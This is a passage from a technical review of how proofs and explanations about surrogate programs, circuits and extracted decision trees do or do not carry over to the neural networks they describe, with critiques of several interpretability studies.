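| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

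Sampling took less than half a second on average. The proved circuits agree throughout Z and were on average at most about a quarter larger.

A circuit fails this test if it goes wrong on even one input in Z, so the 9.5% for TaxiNet does not mean that its sampled circuits were wrong on most inputs. Failures might be so rare that 300 random inputs from Z would miss them. Three images are a very small sample, and a more thorough sampling method might have found better circuits. The figures also depend on the tolerance. When Hadad, Katz and Bassan required only that a digit circuit keep half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

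The size of Z matters even more. With ε at 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled digit circuits passed, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is too large to explain much. Even with the larger ε, the proof covers only inputs close to the three images, and another picture of the same digit would normally lie outside Z.

The second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Setting them to zero may put the network in a condition that never occurs in practice, so Hadad and colleagues instead let them take any values they could have on inputs close to the original image. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by ordinary methods passed this test. The guarantee is weak when the permitted changes to the image are small, because the removed components then keep nearly their true values, and if no change were allowed, even an empty circuit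 would pass.

They also distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be minimal. In their example, six components feed into a final step that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and 0, where a and b are two inputs and ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The whole network outputs b.

| Level | Requirement | Example circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b |
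| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | b, a, a |
| Subset-minimal | removing any one or more components breaks it | a, a⊕b |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | b |

The locally minimal circuit contains two copies of *a* that cancel out. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so an algorithm that tries removing one component at a time stops before finding the smaller circuit. This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues proved that this condition holds for circuits that must meet both guarantees at once, under some assumptions about the permitted ranges. To find the smallest circuit, they use hitting sets, as other researchers do to find minimum abductive explanations.

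### Stable circuits

A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher happened to use to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this. They run an existing circuit-finding method 1,000 times, each time deleting every example from the data with a probability of, by default, 60% for images. They keep a component only if they can conclude that the method would select it in more than 95% of such runs. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting circuit then stays the same after up to r changes to the data, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

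$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With the threshold τ at 0.95 and the deletion probability p_del at 0.6, r is 1, so the default guarantee for images covers a change to a single example. Larger data sets allow up to 59. The method only has to run the network, so it works on models such as GPT-2 and ResNet-101, which are far larger than those of Hadad and colleagues.

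Stability is a property of the search, so a stable search can still be wrong about N. For example, a method might name the warning light as the cause of the toy car's braking whatever data it received. That method would be stable, but it would be wrong because N ignores the light.

Anani and colleagues also measured the circuits' accuracy, though these results carry no guarantee. For each of 100 kinds of object, they switched off everything outside that object's circuit and counted how often the remaining network recognised the object. On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits were right 95% of the time and used about half as many components as circuits from the underlying method, which were right 83% of the time. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right only 7% of the time.

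Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept itself. But a circuit that is right where the network is nearly always wrong can't explain the network's decisions on those images. The test also gave each circuit only pictures of its own object, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would have scored 100%. Testing faithfulness would require checking whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the network.

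### High fidelity without the network's advantage

A surrogate that agrees closely with the network on the right distribution may still lack the network's advantage over simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them accounted for 78%.

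The 67% is surprisingly low. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, the 11-point gap between them would have to come from errors in the network that are linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's score from 87% to 98%. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the surrogate. The main conclusion holds either way, because no linear surrogate can predict costs better than the best linear model. Whatever the network gained by being non-linear must lie in the 8% that the surrogate misses.

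A second experiment, on California house prices, separates fidelity from performance more clearly. Eshbaugh trained a network on districts with middle incomes. In those districts, the surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's output and predicted prices much less accurately than the network. In the richest districts, its fidelity was about the same, but it predicted prices better than the network.

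Both experiments test predictions of quantities and involve no policies, but they are relevant to what a surrogate can explain. A surrogate that leaves out the source of a racing network's speed can't explain that speed, however high its fidelity. But an investigator who wants to know why a network failed to brake needs a surrogate that fails to brake in the same state, even if it drives badly. The investigator can't infer this from an average fidelity of 92%, but can check it by running the network and the surrogate on the state before the crash.

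## What a proof about the program says about the network

An investigator can run the surrogate and the network on the state before the crash, but that compares them in only one state. A proof about the surrogate usually covers many more states. How much of the proof applies to the network depends on where the two agree and on the kind of claim being proved.

### Rules about behaviour

Suppose a verifier has proved that P and N take the same action in every state of a domain D. Any rule about actions that P obeys throughout D then holds for N as well:

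$$\big[\forall s \in D:\; P(s)=N(s)\big] \wedge \big[\forall s \in D:\; \mathrm{Safe}(s,P(s))\big] \;\Rightarrow\; \forall s \in D:\; \mathrm{Safe}(s,N(s))$$

For example, the one-line program "brake if d is at most 2v − 4" agrees with the toy car's network on all 60 states. We can read from the program that a car at speed 4 brakes when it has four units of road or less. N must do the same, and we know this without querying the verifier again.

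Proofs about whole journeys also hold for the network if D contains every state the program can reach. The network starts in the same state as the program, takes the same action, arrives in the same next state, and so on, so a proof that the program never crashes also proves that the network never crashes.

A proof that P follows a rule can apply to a network that does not fully agree with P. For example, the rule "brake whenever v is at least 3 and d is at most 4" holds for any network that brakes wherever P brakes, whatever it does in other states. The repaired version of N, with its threshold lowered from 4 to 2, meets this condition, so the proof applies to it even though it agrees with P on only 50 of the 60 states. The original N agrees with P on 55 states but breaks the rule.

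### How disagreements add up over a run

When the program and the network disagree in some states, a bound on the network's risk is still possible. Start both in the same state and expose them to the same random events, such as gusts of wind. Until they reach a state where they disagree, they take the same actions and pass through the same states. If they never reach one, both runs are safe or both are unsafe. The network's chance of an unsafe run can therefore exceed the program's only by the chance that a run reaches a disagreement:

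$$\Pr[N \text{ unsafe}] \;\le\; \Pr[P \text{ unsafe}] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \Pr[P \text{ unsafe}] + T\varepsilon$$

Here T is the number of steps, ε_t is the chance that the program's run is in a disagreement state at step t, and ε is the average of these chances. The sum appears because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

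Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 adds 1 to the bound, which makes the bound useless. An ε of 0.00001 adds only 0.01. By the sampling bound, showing that ε is that low requires checking about 300,000 independent states without finding a disagreement.

Counting runs instead of steps gives a tighter bound when disagreements come in clusters. For the driving program that disagrees with its network only in fog, ε is 5% and Tε is 50. But 95% of journeys contain no disagreement, so the network's risk exceeds the program's by at most 5 percentage points.

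Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, ran into this problem with networks that steer five simulated drones, which move around a grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. For each network, they fitted a decision tree with about 1,800 branching points, which agreed with the network 97.9% of the time. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a system, to show that the trees met all five safety requirements. But with 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, the bound on the networks' extra risk was 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1.

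They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes:

| Event | Trees, by model checker | Networks, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures match closely, probably because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. Most occurred in crowded areas, where they seem to have affected target capture more than safety. But the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which by itself shows a collision rate well below the 1% limit, so the result for the trees adds little.

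That result is also weaker than a proof about the trees. The model checker examined two drones at a time and relied on estimates of how the others behave. For teams of seven, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could raise the collision rate by up to 1.68 percentage points. An increase that large would put the rate above 1%, although they write that it would remain well below.

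A high overall agreement rate can also hide errors clustered in one group. If a surrogate disagrees with a classifier on 8% of people, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 20% of the population, the surrogate is wrong for 40% of that group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) shows how someone could exploit this. Its surrogates agreed with black-box classifiers in more than 80% of cases on all four data sets, and in more than 96% on one, yet by standard measures they were less than half as unfair as the classifiers. These surrogates were chosen to look fair, so the experiment shows that a high-fidelity surrogate can conceal unfairness but not how often this happens.

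Even when a proof covers the network itself, it may rely on a surrogate for something else. Verifying a car that brakes based on camera images requires a model of what the camera would show in each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a trained image generator for this. On an emergency-braking benchmark with greyscale images, its method settled every region of the state space, including the 38% that the best earlier verifier had left undecided. No theorem relates the generator's images to a real camera's, so the result applies to a real car only as far as the images are realistic.

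### Explanations that fail where the outputs agree

An abductive explanation of P can be wrong about N even in a state where both take the same action. At (2,5), for instance, both keep going:

| | Is speed 2 enough? | Is distance 5 enough? | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes, P never brakes at speed 2 | yes, P never brakes at distance 5 | {v} and {d} |
| N | no, N brakes at (2,0) | no, N brakes at (5,5) | {v, d} |

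An investigator who treated P's explanation as N's would report that the car kept going because its speed was 2, and that the distance to the obstacle made no difference. But N would have braked at that speed if the obstacle had been right in front of the car.

The explanation fails because it covers every state with speed 2, and P and N disagree in one of them. An explanation of P is sure to hold for N if P and N agree in every state it covers. An explanation with fewer features covers more states, so P and N must agree in more states to guarantee that it holds. P and N disagree in 8% of states. In the other 55 states, P has 70 abductive explanations, and 19 of them (27%) fail for N because of that disagreement.

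Researchers have nevertheless proposed computing formal explanations on a simpler surrogate, because the queries are much faster. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that this relies on the conjecture that such an explanation is accurate enough for the original model, which nobody had shown in practice. Two years later, *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) still listed this as an open question.

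A verifier can still check P's explanation against N as a guess, just as it could check a guess from a trained language model. For "the speed is 2", the verifier would return (2,0), and the investigator would know to add the distance to the explanation.

### When one language model explains another

The same problem arises when researchers study a language model they can inspect and hope that the results apply to one they can't. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well this works for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages, so it concerns classification, not policies. For each prompt x, they recorded how strongly the model favoured "yes", and how much that changed when they deleted sentence i:

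$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{no}\mid x)}, \qquad a_i(x)=\ell(x)-\ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. An r² of 1 would be perfect agreement. These are the medians over all pairs:

| Prompts | r² for answers (ℓ) | r² for effects of deletions (a) |
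|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the top two rows, models seem to agree much more about answers than about which parts of the text matter. The contrast is less clear in the other rows, which all use sentence deletions. Two models that usually know the right answer will both lean towards "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on the other, which produces a high r² even if their confidence within each set is barely related. Among questions with the same true answer, most of the gap disappears, and it reverses when both models are right.

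The models agree only moderately on the effects of deletions. Repeated measurements of the same model gave an r² of at least 0.91, so noise explains little of the disagreement. Similar internals do not ensure agreement either. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of deletions on another.

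In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, the surrogate, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B, identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence with the most words in common scored 63%, and guessing scored 29%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. An auditor could therefore rely more on Qwen's explanations for the first group, but nearly one in five of those would still be wrong.

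Chlenski and colleagues did not train any model to imitate another, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better. Their test also requires the probabilities that the closed model gives to its answers. These are not available for the Claude and GPT-5 families, so they had to leave those out.

### Agreement in behaviour leaves the mechanism open

An abductive explanation is a claim about inputs and outputs, so if P and N agreed on the whole domain, every explanation of P would hold for N. Claims about how N computes its decisions would still not carry over. Compare these two programs:

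- brake if d is at most 2v − 4
- brake if d is at most 2v − 4 and d is at most 6

Both programs agree with N in all 60 states, because 2v − 4 is never more than 6 when the top speed is 5. If a new engine lets the car reach speed 6, N and the first program will brake at a distance of 8, but the second program will not. N's weights show which program matches it at speed 6, which no proof about the original 60 states could have shown.

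In larger networks, even examining the internals may leave several possible explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and that researchers can interpret a single circuit in several ways. One algorithm can also match the activity in different parts of the same network.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same in GPT-2. They searched for a small circuit that could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name while the rest of the model was switched off. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, but both produced the right name every time.

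They later found a circuit for the task with only three connections. They could remove any one of the three and still find another good circuit, so none of them is essential. They conclude that a circuit is one way the model can do the task, and that researchers should stop presenting it as the only way.

### Building a circuit that a solver can check

Somani wanted a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 that provably follows a simple program. The tasks were to close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double, and to close a bracket with the right kind of bracket. Somani first tried to find the circuits in a trained model. Each round chose circuits using one set of prompts, tested them once on new prompts, and then added those prompts to the set for the next round:

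| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuits | New prompts | Quotation circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | all correct | 247 correct |
| B | 512 | 256 | all correct | 255 correct |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 correct | all correct |

By round C, the quotation circuit had 17 connections and still made a mistake. The bracket circuit made none, but it hardly simplified the model, since it had 340 connections and used all 144 attention heads. Both tasks need essentially the same procedure, finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference in size must come from how the model happened to learn them.

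Somani then stopped looking for an exact circuit and built one. The domain was now a fixed list of all 1,280 prompts from round C, half for each kind of quotation mark. An automatic search produced short programs to replace two attention heads. Each program selects which earlier words to draw on, using only the words and their positions.

The retrained model did not depend on the programs added to it. It closed every quotation correctly, but it made the same decisions when Somani deleted both programs, because the original model had a backup route. Before any retraining, the original model was already right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts without the two heads, so retraining fixed only the other 24.

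The final version therefore froze every weight outside the two program heads. Anything the remaining weights learn disappears when the programs do, so training could not create a new way round them. The backup route stayed as it was. One of the heads turned out to be unnecessary, which left a circuit of three connections: from the input words to the model's first MLP, from there to one program head, and from the head to the output. Somani proved four properties of it over the 1,280 prompts:

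| Property | What the proof covers |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The circuit chooses the same mark as a simple reference program on every prompt. |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant parts of a prompt, within the list, does not change the choice. |
| Necessity | Deleting any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts. |
| Robustness | Changing every number in the circuit's final internal state by up to 0.01 never changes the choice. |

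A computer could check agreement by running the circuit on the whole list, as Somani acknowledges. Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many internal states. If m is the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and u and u′ are the lists of weights that produce their scores, the choice survives any change smaller than

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\lVert u-u' \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. The smallest ρ for any prompt was 0.015. All the proofs together took 67 seconds.

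A separate experiment shows that a solver can find an error that testing on examples misses. Somani took a quotation circuit from other researchers' work, trained a small network to imitate it, and searched for a program that described it. One program matched every example. The solver then found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double quotation mark while the circuit and the small network chose a single one. The program therefore described the circuit incorrectly, even though its answer looks like the better punctuation.

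Somani lists the limits of the main proof. It does not show that the original model's attention follows the program, or that the original model contains a three-connection circuit. It does not cover prompts outside the list, and the solver found a counterexample among those prompts. It compares only the two quotation marks, not every word the model could produce, and does not extend to brackets at this scale or to the language model as a whole.

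The proof describes the circuit with everything else switched off. In normal use the rest of the model is also running, and through the backup route it would choose the right mark on 98% of the prompts without either program. The proof therefore does not show that the program is why the complete model gets those prompts right.

### From an extracted program back to the network

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) comes closer to a proof about a trained network. Its networks are policies with a memory. At each step, the network reads the symbol in one cell of an unlimited grid, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. It learns arithmetic from records of an expert program's actions, which leave out the program's internal states. After training on 25 records of binary addition with numbers of up to three digits, some of the networks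 added 5,000-digit numbers, which took 50 million correct actions in a row.

The researchers had good reason not to treat this as proof. They constructed another program that matches the expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate a safe test length for every pair of such programs. A test length is safe if agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on every longer input. Their argument uses two programs that each simulate a third program for as many steps as the input is long, and act differently only if it halts. An algorithm that calculated safe test lengths could therefore be used to determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

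Papazov and colleagues extracted a small program from each network and proved properties of the program. Barez and colleagues trace the general idea to work in the 1990s that described recurrent networks as machines with a finite number of states. Papazov and colleagues used two extraction methods. The first records the network's memory, a list of numbers, during many runs and treats lists that are close together as the same state. If a state leads to conflicting actions, the method tries again with a smaller distance. The second works on networks whose weights are probabilities. Further training pushes nearly all the probability onto one next state and one action in each situation, and the program keeps only the most likely ones.

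Eight proofs, which GPT-6 Astra generated and the researchers checked, show that the extracted programs are correct on inputs of any length. The proofs cover addition and multiplication, in binary and decimal, and a program that can simulate any binary Turing machine.

Each method needs a further assumption before its proofs apply to the network. For the method that groups memories, the assumption is that recording more runs would never change the extracted program. In binary addition, the program stopped changing at the fourth of 100 recorded runs. In decimal multiplication, it changed as late as the 1,870th of 2,000, so there is much less reason to think it had settled.

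For the method that uses probabilities, the network's memory must stay close to the program's state. Write h_t for the memory at step t, and e_t for the list with a 1 for the program's current state and 0 everywhere else. The assumption is that, for some fixed ε,

$$\lVert h_t-e_t \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon \;\text{ at every step of every run}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu > \varepsilon+2\rho$$

where μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the memory is exactly e_t, and ρ now stands for the largest rounding error in an action's score. A drift of ε in the memory can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can reduce it by at most 2ρ. If μ is larger than both together, the right action always wins, and the network and the program never part.

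The experiments make this plausible. After the extra training, the largest probability in each situation was within about 0.00000012 of 1 for the arithmetic networks. But that only limits the drift in one step, and as with Tε, a tiny error at each step can become a large one over a long run. If the drift built up at this rate and nothing corrected it, the right action could lose its lead after about four million steps, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take 50 million. The drift may correct itself whenever two states lead to the same next state, but the researchers haven't proved that it does, and they state that their experiments prove neither assumption.

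### Is behaviour enough?

People who use these methods can reply that they don't need to know the mechanism. A regulator approving a braking system wants to know whether the car will brake in time, and it makes no difference whether the network calculates 2v − d or has in effect memorised a table. An investigator asking which inputs forced a decision also wants to know about behaviour. With a shield, the operator doesn't even need the program and the network to agree.

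This reply is right as long as the car stays within the declared domain and nobody changes the network. But to prove that the program agrees exactly with N, a verifier has to analyse N over the whole domain, and if it can do that, it can usually check a safety rule on N directly, without the program. The program is useful when people have many questions, because after one hard proof about N they can answer them from the program, or when reading it leads them to questions that nobody had thought to ask.

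A developer who changes the network's weights has to run the verifier again, because the old proof of agreement no longer applies. The developer also has to know which weights to change, and a proof about behaviour doesn't help with that. Even a proof about a circuit can mislead. If a developer tried to stop Somani's model from closing quotations by deleting both program heads, including the one in the verified circuit, the model would still choose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

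## Whether a short program is one that people understand

Reading a program can raise new questions. For example, under the toy car's one-line rule, "brake if d is at most 2v − 4", the distance at which the car brakes grows linearly with speed. A real car's stopping distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, so an engineer who reads the rule may ask whether it would still be safe in a faster car. Few readers would notice this problem in the table of N's decisions in all 60 states, although it describes the same behaviour.

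### Short in which language?

This rule fits on one line because the DSL allows arithmetic. If the DSL could only compare a feature with a fixed number, the program would need four clauses with eight comparisons. It would brake if any of these held:

- v is at least 2 and d is at most 0
- v is at least 3 and d is at most 2
- v is at least 4 and d is at most 4
- v is at least 5 and d is at most 6

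With speeds up to 50 and distances up to 100, the list would grow to 49 clauses, while the inequality would stay the same. The list is still easier to use for some purposes. Someone who wants to know when the car brakes at speed 5 can look it up without doing any arithmetic.

A DSL can also make a program short by having a rich vocabulary. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* takes a few lines to define a fork, a chess tactic in which a player moves a piece to a square from which it attacks two opposing pieces. The definition is short because it uses a ready-made term for "attacks", which has to cover how every piece moves. Chess players already know this, but a beginner would have to learn it before the definition made sense. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point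 out that even a neural network is a program, in a DSL whose operations add layers and nodes.

Counting branches can also understate a program's complexity. Hu and colleagues limited their scheduling programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand. A program of that depth can still have 15 conditions, each a weighted sum with six learned numbers.

### Exact trees and how they grow

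Many surrogate programs are short because they are inexact. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025), a TU Dortmund dissertation, instead converts ReLU networks into typed affine decision structures, which are decision trees that compute exactly the same function as the network. The conversion runs the network on symbols instead of numbers, and the tree branches wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed along a path, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the tree stores this formula at the end of the path.

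Suppose a network for the toy car adds ReLU(v − 2) to ReLU(5 − d) and brakes if the total is at least 4. Its exact tree has four paths:

| Is v above 2? | Is d below 5? | Total | The network brakes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | v − d + 3 | d is at most v − 1 |
| yes | no | v − 2 | never, because v is at most 5 |
| no | yes | 5 − d | d is at most 1 |
| no | no | 0 | never |

The third row reveals that this network brakes even when the car is stationary, if an obstacle is one unit away.

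The tree can have a path for each of the 2ⁿ on-off patterns of n ReLUs. Many of these paths are impossible because their conditions contradict one another, and Schlüter's method removes them. For a single layer of n ReLUs with k inputs, the number of regions that remain is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$$

With two inputs and 20 ReLUs in one hidden layer, the maximum number of regions is 211 instead of about a million. With eight inputs and 64 ReLUs, it is about 5.1 billion. A trained network may have far fewer regions than the maximum, but an exact tree can easily be too long to read, like the 16-million-line program that Huang and colleagues obtained from a transformer before pruning.

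One way to stay exact is to look at only part of the tree. Schlüter plots two-dimensional slices of the input space, which show exactly where the network's decision changes as two inputs vary and the others stay fixed. The alternative is to limit the tree's size and accept some errors.

### Measuring readability without readers

To choose a limit, we need to know which programs people can read, but user studies are expensive. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that could replace these studies. They fitted about 40,000 simpler policies to trained networks for 16 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. The simpler policies were linear rules, decision trees, "oblique" trees (whose tests compare weighted sums) and very small neural networks.

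Kohler and colleagues wanted to measure *simulatability*, or how easily a person can work out a policy's action from the state. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of working through one decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ greatly for a tree, because each decision uses only one path. Before measuring, they rewrote every policy as plain Python, with each calculation written out in full. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got nearly the same scores.

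Trees were easier than neural networks when judged by time, but a small network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. No type of policy offered the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. A small neural network was best for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for Pong. Simplifying a policy didn't always reduce reward, and in Pong only the simpler policies succeeded. But none of the simpler policies reached the target score in the game Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers.

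Kohler and colleagues support their measurements by showing that these lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, such as that trees are easier to understand than equations, but they did not test the new policies on people. Multiplying by 30.83 takes a person longer than multiplying by 2, but takes a computer the same time. Renaming "speed" to "x7" also makes a program smaller but harder to read. The measurements are probably useful for comparing two trees with the same features, but less so for comparing a tree with an equation.

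### Language models as readers

Bashir and colleagues used language models in place of people. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line description. A second copy is given only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. A third checks the explanation for jargon. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behaviour matches the original's in the best of five attempts.

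They tested this on programs that play a strategy game, 20 written by a synthesiser and 10 by people. They then added useless lines that made the programs harder to read without changing what they did. The figures show how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original:

| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a synthesiser | 94% | 87% | 73% |
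| Written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The 73% is no better than chance here, because another program picked at random from the synthesiser's set also matched the original on 73% of actions.

The scores therefore fall when a program contains more clutter. Bashir and colleagues did not check whether people's understanding also falls, and they say user studies should remain the standard. They also warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people meant to learn from the program.

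The scores also depend on which language model does the reading. Current models can turn some networks' weights into working programs, so a network that no person could read might get a high score. Hu and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.1 explain one of their scheduling programs, and it identified the features that mattered most in each condition. They demonstrated this on only one program, and a factory manager might still not understand the explanation.

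### Asking people to follow a tree

Some researchers have tested programs on people, usually in small studies. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contacted AI experts and asked which of four types of policy for Pong was the most interpretable, and 19 people answered. Participants were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so their answers are mostly first impressions.

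*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) tested understanding more directly. In about 20 minutes, participants used short logic programs to answer 144 questions about robots' decisions, choosing between two answers or saying they were unsure. Accuracy was always above 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but the researchers call the experiment minimal.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, studied 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. SILVER, a method from 2025, uses SHAP scores to turn a policy into a simple rule. Qian and Zhao extended it to Atari games with many possible actions. They compute SHAP scores for many states, sort the states into one group per action, and pick a state on the border between each pair of groups. They then record the network's action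 in each border state and fit a surrogate, such as a decision tree, to these actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so this gives only 36 border states.

Fidelity and performance often diverged. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for another game, RoadRunner, agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network.

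In the study, each participant received a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Qian and Zhao recorded participants' accuracy, response times and trust in the tree. The tree's features are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one question, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5. The tree tests whether these are at most 14,173.3, 2,304.7 and 6,694.6, respectively. All three are, so the tree chooses action 7.

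The study's questions were about the tree's actions, not the network's, and anyone who can compare numbers can answer such questions without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. Every participant had the tree, so the study can't show how much it helped. Qian and Zhao's conclusion that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent is therefore much too strong.

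*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted surrogates to every state the network visited instead of a few border states, and reported a study with 50 participants. The printed trees stop at a depth of three to keep them legible, but the reported scores are for the full trees. The study also seems to have used the wrong tree. Its questions give feature values in the thousands, which fit the tree from the earlier paper, but the new tree's worked example tests different features against thresholds of about 20 or less.

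Qian and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain the tree's decisions in words. Its explanation for one state was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This only restates the tree's tests, because the features have no meaning for the model to describe.

Trees for landing a spacecraft are much easier to understand because their features are physical quantities, so a reader can judge whether a rule makes sense. For example, one path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and its rate of rotation is below a threshold.

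The shortest tree in *ReShap*, "always choose action 8", is also useful. It describes one of the Ms. Pac-Man networks, which chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. A developer would learn immediately from the tree that the network had chosen the same action throughout those games, whatever was on the screen. Qian and colleagues nevertheless treat this case as uninformative because any surrogate can match it.

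### Conditions that make no difference

People can follow a tree correctly and still misunderstand why it chose an action. Written as a tree, the toy car's program P first tests whether the speed v is at least 3 and, if so, whether the distance d is at most 4. At (5,8), the path is "the speed is at least 3 and the distance is more than 4, so keep going". But P never brakes at distance 8, so the speed made no difference. Testing the distance first causes the same problem at (1,3), where the path would include the distance although P keeps going at speed 1 whatever the distance.

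In 2020, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva proved that a path in a decision tree can be arbitrarily longer than an abductive explanation of the same decision. Suppose a tree checks 20 sensors in turn and brakes as soon as one detects an obstacle. If only the last sensor detects one, the path has 20 conditions, but the abductive explanation has one, because that sensor's reading is enough to force the decision. They also tested trees that standard software had learned from public data, and most of these had paths with unnecessary conditions.

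Some redundancy is easy to see. The spacecraft path in *ReShap* tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05 and later whether it is at most −0.1, which makes the first test unnecessary. The redundancy of the speed condition in P's path is harder to see, because the other condition on the path does not imply it, so we have to check the rest of the tree. A computer can do this quickly even for a large tree, so there is little reason to show people the raw path as the explanation of a decision.

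### Do abductive explanations help people?

There are few user studies of abductive explanations. The closest evidence is on anchors, which are conditions under which a model almost always makes the same decision, though without a proof that it must. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) found that people predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs with less effort and higher precision using anchors than using LIME-style weighted lists of features.

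This result may not carry over to explanations with proofs, which are often much longer, as with the nine features needed for German credit risk. People may find so many conditions harder to remember and apply. When a decision has several abductive explanations, people may also assume the one they see is the only one.

Readers could also infer too much from an explanation. Someone who understands the explanation {v} at (1,3) can use it to predict what N does at (1,0), but not at (2,3). A good study would test readers on both states and count "I can't tell" as the right answer for the second.

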